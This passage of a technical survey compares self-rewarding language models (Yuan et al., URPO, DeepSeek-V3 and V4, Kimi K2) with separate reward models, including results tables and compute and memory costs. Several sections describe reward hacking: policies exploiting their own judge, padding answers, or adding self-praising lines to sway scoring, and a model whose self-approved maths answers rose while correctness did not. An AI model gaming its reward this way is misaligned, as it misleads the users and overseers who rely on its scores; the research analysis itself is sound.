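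The rejected answers proved essential. The team also tried adding 11,254 of the model's own perfect-scoring answers to the SFT data, without rejected answers or DPO. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

### Results on Llama 2 70B

Only two of the three iterations that Yuan and colleagues count used pairs the model made itself, 3,964 in one and 6,942 in the other. The first iteration was the SFT stage.

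| | SFT, example answers only | SFT with judging examples | After 3,964 pairs | After 6,942 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code, reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

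The final model had a higher win rate against GPT-4 Turbo than Anthropic's Claude 2 (17.19%), an older version of GPT-4 (15.76%) and Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B (13.87%), which started from the same pretrained model and was trained using over a million human annotations. On 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the final model to the SFT baseline 62.5% of the time and the baseline 9.8% of the time, with the rest ties. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and found that the advantage over the baseline grew with each round.

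The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Its agreement with human rankings rose by 13.6 points when the team added judging examples filtered using human rankings, but by only 3.0 points over the two rounds of self-training. The test set had 541 examples with an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, or roughly 190 prompts and 500 pairs. A 3-point gain is therefore about 15 pairs. Still, the judge's rank correlation with human judgements also rose, from 0.28 to 0.35, even though the team added no new judging examples.

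The loop depends heavily on those initial judging examples. When the team left them out, the model often broke the scoring format or gave almost everything a 4, and the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The resulting models improved on the baseline but performed far worse than those trained on the judging examples.

### Doubts about the gains

By the final round, the answers were 2.3 times as long as at the start. The AlpacaEval figures are raw win rates, with no correction for the grader's bias toward long answers. The length-controlled version, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, uses a statistical model to separate the effect of length from that of quality and estimate the win rate with no difference in length. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 9.94% to 20.44% came from better quality. The human comparison is some reassurance, but it was small, the researchers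 did the judging, and people can favour long answers too.

Mathematics gained little from the method. The MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose by 0.34 points after the judging examples, compared with 0.55 for the other categories. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues note that their starting prompts contained few reasoning tasks, and suggest that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. A model that can't solve a problem may also be poorly placed to judge which of its four attempts is right. In an extreme case from Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model with its reasoning suppressed trained on its own verdicts, and the share of its GSM8K answers that it passed rose from 72% to 94% while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language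 Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution, which may be easier than judging the whole.

The model also had outside help. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, but this probably matters little because the trained models wrote usable prompts in a check of 30 cases. The help with choosing a checkpoint matters more. Every 200 training steps, the team had Claude 2 compare the policy's answers to 253 prompts with those from the previous checkpoint, and used the results to decide when to stop training. If training on its own scores had begun to make the policy's answers worse, these comparisons could have revealed it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the policy would have done using only its own judgement.

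The wording of the judging prompt had a bigger effect than any of the training. The team tried another prompt that had the judge choose one of five described levels of quality instead of adding up points. With the model trained only on example answers, agreement with human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. Random ordering would get about half of the pairs right, so the judge probably gave many answers the same score, which would count as a miss. But the rank correlation was also negative, at −0.18. Training on judging examples might make a model less sensitive to wording, though the team didn't report a test of this. The team needed human rankings to find out which prompt was better, so a developer with no human preference data could have picked the worse one without knowing.

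The most serious gap is that the experiment includes no comparison with a separate reward model. Yuan and colleagues could have trained one on the same human rankings and used it to label pairs in the same iterative DPO loop. Without that run, we can't rule out that the gains came from repeated training on fresh answers, which could work with any reasonable judge. They also didn't test keeping the first judge for both rounds, so the experiment doesn't show that updating the judge helped.

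### Replications on newer models

Other groups have since repeated the experiment with length-controlled win rates. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which proposes having a model also judge its own judgements, includes a plain self-rewarding run for comparison. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) include such runs too. The table gives the results of these plain runs. The groups used different graders and training data, so the change within a row is more informative than the differences between rows.

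| Starting model | Source | Rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | 4 | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wang and colleagues | 4 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wang and colleagues | 4 | 8.7% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Wang and colleagues | 4 | 20.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wang and colleagues | 4 | 11.5% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Wang and colleagues | 4 | 12.7% | 25.5% |
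| Mistral 7B | Zhou and colleagues | 3 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Zhou and colleagues | 3 | 23.5% | 24.0% |

The Llama 3 8B Instruct run is the best evidence against the concern that the gains come from longer answers. When several answers had similar scores, the training code picked the shortest good answer as the chosen one and the longest bad answer as the rejected one. Average length rose only slightly, from 1,943 to 2,005 characters, while the win rate rose by 10 points.

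However, the judge in that run did not steadily improve. On 170 fixed pairs, it agreed with GPT-4 51.5% of the time before self-training and 53.0% after the last round, with ups and downs in between. A judge so close to guessing could still train a better policy, perhaps partly because the training pairs were easier. Each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring of seven answers, with each score averaged over 11 judgements. On pairs it had selected this way, the judge agreed with GPT-4 64.4% of the time after the last round.

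Raw win rates can be misleading, as the results for Mistral 7B Instruct show. Its raw win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate peaked at 26.7% after one round and then fell.

The two results for the base version of Mistral 7B are harder to reconcile. One likely cause of the difference is the quality of the initial judge. In the run with no gain, the judge scored about 50% on RewardBench, no better than chance. For the run that gained 13 points, Wang and colleagues took their judging examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated scores, and kept only those where GPT-4o's ranking matched the scores. Their policy therefore learned to judge with help from much stronger models before it judged itself. The training prompts and the graders also differed between the runs, so this explanation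 is tentative. The tiny gain on Llama 3.2 3B would fit it, since a small model is likely to be a poor judge.

Even when the loop works, its training signal tends to weaken over successive rounds. On Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank to a ninth over four rounds. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too, which leaves DPO less contrast to learn from. DPO's update depends on the difference between the directions that would make each answer more likely, and those directions almost cancel when the two answers are near-paraphrases. Wang and colleagues maintained the contrast by taking many of the rejected answers from the original SFT model and some of the chosen ones from a temporary, further-trained copy of the policy. After two rounds of this, the length-controlled win rate was 27.9%, compared with 19.9% after four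 ordinary rounds.

Some of these groups also ran the comparison missing from the original experiment, with an external judge labelling the pairs. On base Mistral 7B, training with a separate reward model gave a length-controlled win rate of 15.9%, compared with 10.7% for self-judging. On Llama 3.1 8B, a separate 13-billion-parameter judge gave a higher raw win rate than self-judging, 28.9% to 19.7%, but the two were level once the benchmark controlled for length. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 34-billion-parameter reward model left the policy at 24.6% after one round, below the 26.9% from self-judging and slightly below where it started.

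A fourth comparison, *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), produced the worst result for self-evaluation. It tested two models of about 7 billion parameters on science, common-sense and mathematics questions. Two rounds of self-labelling cut Llama 2's average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%. Self-labelling made little difference to Llama 3. An external reward model raised Llama 2's accuracy to 59.4%, but it had access to the correct answers, so the comparison was unfair. The models scored their own answers using the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, because written judgements had worked even less well at this size.

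None of the four external judges was trained on the same preference data as the self-judging policy, so the comparisons confound the effect of using a separate judge with the effect of how well the judge was trained. Modest changes to the loop can also reverse the ranking. Zhou and colleagues used a pair only when the policy's written verdict and its probability ratio favoured the same answer, trained the two to agree, and corrected for length. With these changes, base Mistral 7B reached 24.9%, compared with 15.9% with the external reward model, although the external run had none of these changes.

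## The case for self-evaluation: a model that scores its own answers during reinforcement learning

Yuan and colleagues trained a policy on its own judgments in rounds. In each round, a frozen copy of the policy labelled thousands of pairs of answers and the policy trained on them with DPO. The judge was updated only when the round ended. Lu and colleagues moved the judging inside the reinforcement learning loop. In their method, URPO, published in July 2025, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, scores them itself and learns from the scores with GRPO. The updated policy then judges the next batch. On models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this gave better AlpacaEval results than training against a separate reward model. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have used self-judging on models about a hundred times that size or more, but neither has reported a comparison with a separate judge.

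Yuan and colleagues added no new judging examples after SFT, and relied on the model becoming a better judge as a by-product of learning to answer better. Lu and colleagues argue instead that a policy needs outside labels to become a reliable judge, because otherwise it may learn to exploit weaknesses in its own scoring. So URPO keeps the preference data that a separate reward model would have used, and trains the policy on it.

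### Three kinds of prompt in one batch

GRPO needs a prompt, a group of rollouts and a reward for each rollout. Lu and colleagues put all their training data into that form, so a single batch can mix three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | What the policy writes | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A maths or coding problem | Eight solutions | A program checks each solution |
| A question with several answers whose ranking is known | Eight lists of scores for those answers | Agreement between each list and the known ranking |
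| An open-ended request | Eight answers | The policy writes one more list, scoring all eight |

The problems come from a public set of about 105,000 maths questions and 14,000 coding tasks, and the open-ended requests come from a public collection of 180,000. The preference data combines five datasets, including HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. The scores in UltraFeedback were generated by AI rather than by people. Each batch has 256 prompts, which produce 2,048 rollouts, and the main run used equal proportions of the three kinds of data.

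Lu and colleagues left out open-ended requests for the first 100 steps. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was only a little better than chance at picking the better answer on RewardBench, so rewards based on its judgement would have been mostly noise. After about 25,600 prompts of problem-solving and practice judging, they added the open-ended requests and the policy began to grade its own answers. The practice judging continued to the end of the run.

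Lu and colleagues also changed two settings that matter for a policy that judges itself. Standard GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so each token of a long bad answer is penalized less than each token of a short one, and bad answers can get longer. They removed that division. They also set the KL penalty to zero to give a weak starting model more freedom to explore. Without that penalty, the practice judging is the main protection against the judge and the policy going wrong together.

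### Practice at judging

In the practice judging, the policy writes a list of scores for $N$ answers to a question. The reward for the list is Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big].$$

Here $s_i$ is the policy's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is the answer's place in the known ranking, with higher numbers for better answers. Each pair of answers contributes 1 if the policy's scores order it correctly, −1 if they order it incorrectly and 0 if the scores tie. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, so $\tau$ runs from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

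Suppose the known order of three answers is A, B, C from best to worst, and the policy scores them 8, 5 and 6. It correctly ranks A above B and A above C, but wrongly ranks C above B. The sum over the three pairs is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so $\tau = 1/3$. If the policy had scored them 8, 6 and 6, the tied pair would have contributed 0 and $\tau$ would have been 2/3.

A tie scores higher than a mistake, but it is rarely the best choice. If the policy has a 55% chance of ordering a pair correctly, choosing that order gives an expected reward of $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.1$, while a tie gives zero. Learning to avoid ties also helps the judge score answers for GRPO, which learns little from tied scores.

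GRPO then compares the lists with one another. Suppose the policy writes four lists for the same item (URPO uses eight) and they earn rewards of 1, 1, 1/3 and −1. The mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. The list with one mistake is neither reinforced nor discouraged, because its reward equals the group mean. In a group of mostly perfect lists, the same list would get a negative advantage.

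This also limits what the policy can learn from the practice. If all eight lists put a pair of answers in the same wrong order, they all earn −1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the item. GRPO can improve a judgement that the policy sometimes gets right, but a mistake that the policy makes every time will remain unless training on other items happens to correct it.

### Scores for its own answers

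On an open-ended request, the policy scores its own eight answers, and GRPO uses those scores directly as rewards. The rewards train how the policy answers but not how it judges, because there is no known ranking of the answers to check its scores against.

That leaves a mismatch between how the policy learns to judge and how URPO uses its judgements. Kendall's $\tau$ depends only on order, while a GRPO advantage also depends on spacing. Suppose two judges both rank four answers correctly, but one scores them 9, 8, 7 and 1 and the other 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both would earn a perfect $\tau$ in practice. As rewards, their scores give different advantages:

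| Answer | Advantage from 9, 8, 7, 1 | Advantage from 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.88 | 1.34 |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| Worst | −1.69 | −1.34 |

Training on the first judge's scores makes the third answer more likely, while training on the second's makes it less likely. The practice judging doesn't favour either way of spacing the scores, so the spacing depends on the policy's habits. A Bradley-Terry reward model does learn spacing, but the reward model of that general type did worst in URPO's experiments, so the problem may not matter much in practice.

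### URPO against two separate reward models

For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained two separate reward models on the same preference data. One outputs a single number, and the other writes a list of scores for a group of answers, as URPO's policy does. They froze each model and used it to score open-ended answers in an ordinary GRPO run, while a program still checked the maths and code. GPT-4o graded the AlpacaEval answers. The maths figure is the average of six benchmarks.

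| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model | URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 41.61 | 36.40 | 42.24 | 44.84 |
| | Maths | 24.73 | 32.08 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | AlpacaEval | 14.53 | 28.32 | 39.38 | 42.36 |
| | Maths | 26.57 | 30.34 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 20.75 | – | 36.77 | 39.25 |
| | Maths | 18.81 | – | 39.75 | 39.57 |
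| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker) | AlpacaEval | 28.70 | – | 36.15 | 41.49 |
| | Maths | 18.87 | – | 26.42 | 27.43 |

On AlpacaEval, URPO beat the generative reward model from all four starting points, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. This consistency is the best evidence for URPO. Any one of these gaps could be partly luck, since AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and the table has one figure per pipeline, with no repeated runs, but luck is less likely to explain four gaps in the same direction. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the win rates are corrected for length, however, so longer answers might explain some of the advantage.

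The main result on Qwen2.5-7B is less impressive next to the starting point. The base model scored 41.61 on AlpacaEval before this training. URPO added 3.2 points, the generative reward model added 0.6, and the scalar reward model made the policy worse. The base model's score is surprisingly high for a model with no instruction training, only 1.5 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat version. Perhaps Qwen's pretraining data already contained many instructions and answers. Whatever the reason, it left little room for any judge to improve the policy.

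The second starting point has the opposite problem, because SFT on a public dataset had cut its AlpacaEval score to 14.53. Lu and colleagues suspect that the dataset had a poor balance of examples. URPO raised the score to 42.36, the best recovery of the three, but that is less than a point above the base model's score before SFT. Qwen3-8B and Llama leave more room for improvement and are probably the fairer tests.

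Reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B was unstable and its performance collapsed, so Lu and colleagues switched to OctoThinker, a version of Llama with extra training on reasoning data. They conclude that a base model needs some competence for this kind of training to work. That seems right for reinforcement learning in general, and it applies even more to a policy that also has to supply its own rewards.

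The maths results are weaker evidence for self-evaluation than they look. URPO beat the generative reward model by 3.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.2 after SFT and 1.0 on Llama, and it was 0.2 points behind on Qwen3-8B. Most of the 3-point lead comes from four sets of about 30 competition problems each. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, URPO scored 17.08 and the generative reward model 13.33, a difference of roughly one problem.

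Better self-given scores also could not have directly improved maths, because a program awarded the maths rewards in every pipeline and the self-given scores applied only to open-ended requests. A URPO run with no open-ended requests, and so no self-grading, still averaged 35.03. Most of the gain in the maths score on Qwen2.5-7B therefore came without the policy judging its own answers. The practice at judging is one possible explanation for the gain, since the policies in the other pipelines never saw the preference data.

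The case for self-evaluation therefore holds only for open-ended answers. On these, a small model that practises judging while it learns to answer can do slightly better than one trained with a frozen reward model on the same preference data, at least when GPT-4o grades the answers. The team also doesn't need a separate reward model.

### DeepSeek-V3: a vote among its own verdicts

DeepSeek had tried self-judging before URPO, with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model it released in December 2024. The company used fixed rules wherever a program could check the answer. For other questions, it trained a separate reward model from V3's own SFT checkpoint, on preference data that included both the reward and the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek hoped the reasoning would reduce reward hacking.

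In broader settings, DeepSeek had V3 judge answers itself and took a vote among its judgments. It based this on constitutional AI, an Anthropic approach in which a model judges answers against written principles. It is unclear how DeepSeek divided the work between V3 and the separate reward model. For example, the reward model scored creative writing, but DeepSeek says it also used self-judging for that sort of task.

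V3 was a good judge by the standards of the time. With one verdict per pair, it averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, about level with the best version of GPT-4o (86.7%) and a little behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.7%). A majority vote over six verdicts raised V3's average to 89.6%. Voting helped most on reasoning questions, where the score rose from 84.3% to 89.2%, and didn't help on easy chat questions, where V3 already scored 96.9%.

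These figures also show roughly how much error voting can't fix. If each verdict had an independent 87% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right about 98% of the time, but the actual gain was 2.6 points. Most of V3's mistakes must therefore recur from one verdict to the next, and voting removes only those that don't. For example, if a judge reliably prefers a certain style, all six of its verdicts will reflect that preference.

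DeepSeek reported that self-feedback significantly improved DeepSeek-V3's performance in subjective evaluations, but it gave no results for a version trained without self-feedback. V3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 70.0%, compared with 50.5% for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 was also almost three times as large and differed in many other ways, so the higher win rate is weak evidence that self-feedback helped.

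### Kimi K2: rubrics and a critic that learns from checkable answers

Moonshot's Kimi K2, which came out in the same month as URPO, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes two sources of reward: programs and specialised checks for tasks with clear criteria, and a "self-critique rubric reward" for matters of taste such as creative writing.

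Moonshot first trained the model to judge answers during SFT, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as critic, comparing them in pairs against rubrics and ranking them. Some rubrics apply to all answers and favour those that are clear and to the point, keep a conversation going naturally, and stay on the subject without flattery. Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise the critic weighs the rubrics against its own learned preferences.

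Two further rules exist to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open with praise for the user or the question, and it must not contain any sentence explaining why it is a good answer. A line like "this covers everything you asked for" does nothing for the user, but it might sway a judge, and reinforcement learning will teach the policy to write such lines if they raise its score.

The rubrics discourage disclaimers and hedging, and reward a single decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Moonshot admits that Kimi K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should on questions that are ambiguous or open to dispute. A separate reward model with the same rubrics would have the same fault, because it comes from having to write down what a good answer looks like, not from self-judging as such.

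The most original part of the design is that the critic keeps learning while the policy trains. Moonshot updates the critic with the policy's latest answers to verifiable tasks. If the policy attempts an equation twice and gets it right once, a program can identify the correct solution and check whether the critic preferred it. This gives the critic reliable feedback on the current policy's answers, with no people involved. URPO's practice judging, by contrast, uses a fixed collection of answers, mostly by other models.

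The hope is that training a critic on maths will also make it a better judge of essays. Lu and colleagues found some support for this, since practice on reasoning problems seemed to make their policy a slightly better judge overall. But maths may not be representative of other tasks. The Alibaba team hardly ever saw a right verdict with bad reasons in maths, so a critic trained on maths gets little practice in spotting one. Moonshot reports no test of the critic before and after these updates.

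The way Kimi K2 learns from its rewards also puts more weight on the critic's numbers than GRPO would. For each answer $y_i$, Moonshot's training loss is the square of

$$r(x, y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)},$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average reward for the prompt, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that wrote the answers, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the updates are. The expression is zero when the log-ratio equals the answer's lead over the average, divided by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer that scores 0.5 above average should become $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely. If the critic spreads its scores twice as wide, the target becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times. GRPO would cancel that difference when it divides by the standard deviation. Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns the critic's rankings into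 numbers, though the choice clearly affects how hard the policy trains on them.

It is also unclear whether the actor and the critic share weights. *Kimi K2* states that the model evaluates its own outputs, which suggests one network. But it also says that Moonshot refines "the critic model" during training, which would fit a separate copy just as well. If they share weights, Kimi K2 uses one network as both policy and judge, as URPO does. If they don't, the critic is a separate generative reward model that started as a copy of the policy, and its success would support updating the judge during training rather than merging it with the policy.

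Kimi K2 did well on the kinds of task that its critic judged. It scored 85.0 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 72.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six rivals in Moonshot's comparison. On hard prompts, it scored 54.5, behind Claude Opus 4's 59.7. In July 2025, after about 3,000 votes, it ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous answers. These results show that a developer can build a strong model this way, but not how much the critic contributed, because Moonshot published no version trained with a different judge. Moonshot also kept a separately trained judge, used only to catch factual claims that the source material didn't support.

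*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends the approach from conversation to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and other artefacts. Where a program can check the result, that check still counts towards the reward, and a generative reward model adds a finer assessment of qualities such as the right level of detail or the look of a finished page. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the policy can't score well just by fitting one of them. Moonshot presents these judges as a continuation of Kimi K2's self-critique, but they are less clearly a form of self-evaluation, because it doesn't identify them as the policy itself and used the older Kimi K2 as the judge for some visual puzzles. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company's latest model also went through reinforcement learning on general tasks, coding and agent work.

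### DeepSeek-V4: one network for both jobs

DeepSeek is more explicit about shared weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, and reports that the company no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, DeepSeek writes rubrics for those tasks and uses the actor network itself as the generative reward model. It also applies reinforcement learning to the judging, so one network learns to answer and to judge at the same time, as in URPO.

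The argument for self-evaluation is that the judge can use everything the policy knows about reasoning. DeepSeek claims that this produces "highly robust scoring" and better performance with only a small and varied set of human annotations. If that's true, it removes one of the main expenses of RLHF. But DeepSeek makes the claim in a single paragraph and reports no experiment to support it. It doesn't say what the performance is better than, how many annotations count as a small set, or what reward the network gets for a good judgement. That reward could be Kendall's $\tau$ or NVIDIA's penalty for differing from human scores.

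DeepSeek's decision to have V4 score its own answers is some evidence for self-evaluation. The company had trained a separate reward model for V3 and could easily have afforded another, so its engineers presumably preferred the new method. However, DeepSeek replaced numerical scores with written judgements at the same time as it replaced separate weights with shared ones. NVIDIA has also moved to judges that write out their reasoning, but has kept them separate from the policy. Since both companies use written judgements, it is hard to credit V4's quality to the shared weights.

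There is one more complication. The network that judges itself is not the one that DeepSeek released. DeepSeek first trains a series of specialists, in subjects such as maths, coding and instruction following, and reinforcement learning happens at this stage. It then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of them, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

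where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. The final model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. No judge scores the answer. In earlier versions, DeepSeek had ended with a round of reinforcement learning on all subjects together, and this imitation stage replaces it entirely.

Self-evaluation therefore affects the final model indirectly, through the specialists it copies. If a specialist has learned to overrate its own confident prose, the final model will copy that prose, and no later round of scoring will reinforce or discourage it. However, the final model has no judge of its own to exploit at this stage, and each specialist graded itself only within its own field. Self-evaluation is therefore more limited here than in URPO, where one policy grades its own answers to every kind of open-ended request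 until training ends.

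## Which arrangement costs less to build and run

Putting the policy and the judge in one network cuts memory by only about a tenth if the separate judge would have been the same size as the policy. The computation for each score depends more on whether the judge writes out a verdict than on whether it shares the policy's weights. Self-evaluation saves the most when the alternative is a judge much larger than the policy. Engineers' time may matter as much as memory and computation, but nobody seems to have measured it.

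### Memory

A network needs far more memory during training than when it only scores answers. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into limited memory, gives the usual breakdown for 16-bit training with Adam, the standard optimiser. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. A frozen network needs only the 2 bytes for the weight.

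A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB of memory to train and 14 GB to run. The table applies those figures to a policy, a value model and a reference model, all of that size.

| Set-up | Policy | Value model | Reference model | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate 7B judge | 112 GB | 112 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB | 252 GB |
| PPO, policy as judge | 112 GB | 112 GB | 14 GB | – | 238 GB |
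| GRPO, separate 7B judge | 112 GB | – | 14 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| GRPO, policy as judge | 112 GB | – | 14 GB | – | 126 GB |
| GRPO, separate 235B judge | 112 GB | – | 14 GB | 470 GB | 596 GB |

In PPO with a separate judge, dropping the value model saves 112 GB of memory, and dropping the reward model saves 14 GB. The value model also needs more computation. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that it doubles the computation for training, because it needs its own updates. A frozen reward model makes one pass over each finished answer, and engineers can easily move it to other hardware. Most of the available saving therefore comes from switching to GRPO, which has no value model, rather than from the choice of judge.

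The totals leave out the working memory for the text in progress and the extra copy of the policy that many systems keep for writing rollouts. Including them would make the judge's 14 GB a smaller share of the total. A frozen copy of the policy used as the judge is another network in memory, so it still takes up 14 GB unless it is identical to the reference model. In that case, one frozen network could do both jobs.

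The frozen 235-billion-parameter judge in the last row needs at least six 80 GB GPUs just to hold its weights. Yang and colleagues used a judge of that size for a 30-billion-parameter policy, which by the same accounting takes 480 GB to train, so the judge needed nearly as much memory as the policy's entire training state. The judge uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but this reduces computation, not memory, because the next token may need any of the others. A team can avoid needing this hardware by paying a company for access to a large judge over the internet, but it then pays for every score.

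Here self-evaluation would save as much as the policy itself costs, but it would also remove the larger judge's extra ability.

### Reading an answer and writing a verdict

A language model can process a 1,000-token answer in one pass, but it needs about 300 passes to write a 300-token verdict, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Reading a token and writing one take about the same amount of arithmetic, but every pass must also fetch the model's weights from memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 14 GB per pass. A modern GPU moves roughly 3,000 GB a second, so each written token takes about 5 milliseconds and the whole verdict about 1.4 seconds. The model can read the 1,000-token answer in a single pass, which takes perhaps 30 milliseconds. Serving software narrows the gap by writing many verdicts at once, so that they share each fetch, but the gap remains large. *RLBFF*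 (2025), whose developers trained judges of both kinds, reports a gap of about a hundredfold in both training and use, in line with NVIDIA's estimate. The developers therefore used scalar models to compare versions of their training data, and trained a written judge only on the best one.

The way the judge compares answers matters too. Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts of 800 tokens to a prompt of 200 tokens. A written verdict on a pair takes 300 tokens and a bare list of eight scores takes 40. Leaving out the judge's instructions, the costs are:

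| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, one answer at a time | 8 | 8,000 | 0 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 1 | 6,600 | 40 |
| Written comparison of every pair | 28 | 50,400 | 8,400 |
| The same, in both orders | 56 | 100,800 | 16,800 |

The policy generated 6,400 tokens for the eight answers. Comparing every pair takes more tokens than that, so judging the answers could easily take more compute than generating them.

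URPO's method, group ranking, takes nearly as little compute as the scalar model. It processes fewer tokens, because the prompt appears once instead of eight times. But each token in a prompt interacts with all the earlier ones, so the computation for these interactions grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 6,600 tokens it is still a small part of the total. Its share would be larger with the answers of up to 4,096 tokens that Lu and colleagues allowed, since eight of those make a prompt of nearly 33,000. Ranking also takes more compute if the judge reasons first. A thousand tokens of reasoning would add about 16% to what the policy writes for that prompt.

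Over a whole run, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the scoring cost as

$$C \approx I \times Q \times K \times c,$$

for $I$ updates, $Q$ prompts per update, $K$ rollouts per prompt and a cost of $c$ per score. If the judge compares every pair, $K(K-1)/2$ takes the place of $K$. In the final RLHF stage that Yang and colleagues describe, there were about 30 updates, each with 128 prompts and 120 pairs per prompt. That comes to roughly 460,000 written comparisons.

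Sharing weights causes none of these differences, because a separate model and a policy need the same computation per score if they are the same size and use the same method. A separate model can rank a group of answers in one call, and a policy can compare its own answers in pairs.

### Judging as a share of the whole run

A judge that uses much less compute doesn't make training much faster if other steps take most of the time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports timings for reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where checking the answers takes almost no compute. Generating the rollouts took 81% of the time for each update with an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% with a 30-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, most of the time was spent waiting for a few rollouts that ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens.

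The best measurement with a language model as judge comes from Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO several times on science questions, changing only the judge. Each question had its own rubric, averaging seven or eight criteria, and the judge checked each criterion separately. This multiplies the judge calls again, to about 60 per question for eight rollouts.

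One judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote a yes or no for each criterion. Another was a *probe*, a simple classifier attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The small model reads the answer and the criterion, and the probe uses the model's internal state at the last token to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Only the probe needs training, and GPT-4o labelled the 500 training responses for about $2.43.

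| | 1.7B probe | 8B written judge |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Time for the whole run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's rubric score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The written judge took 10.7 times as long to score, but the whole run took only 1.26 times as long. The judging calls ran in parallel, so their total time exceeds the length of the run, and generating answers and training the policy also took time. Because the judges differed in size as well as method, the result doesn't show how much of the extra time came from writing the judgments. A larger judge didn't always produce a better policy. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model trained a policy that scored only 0.506, possibly because the probe gave many answers nearly the same high score, which left little difference for GRPO to use.

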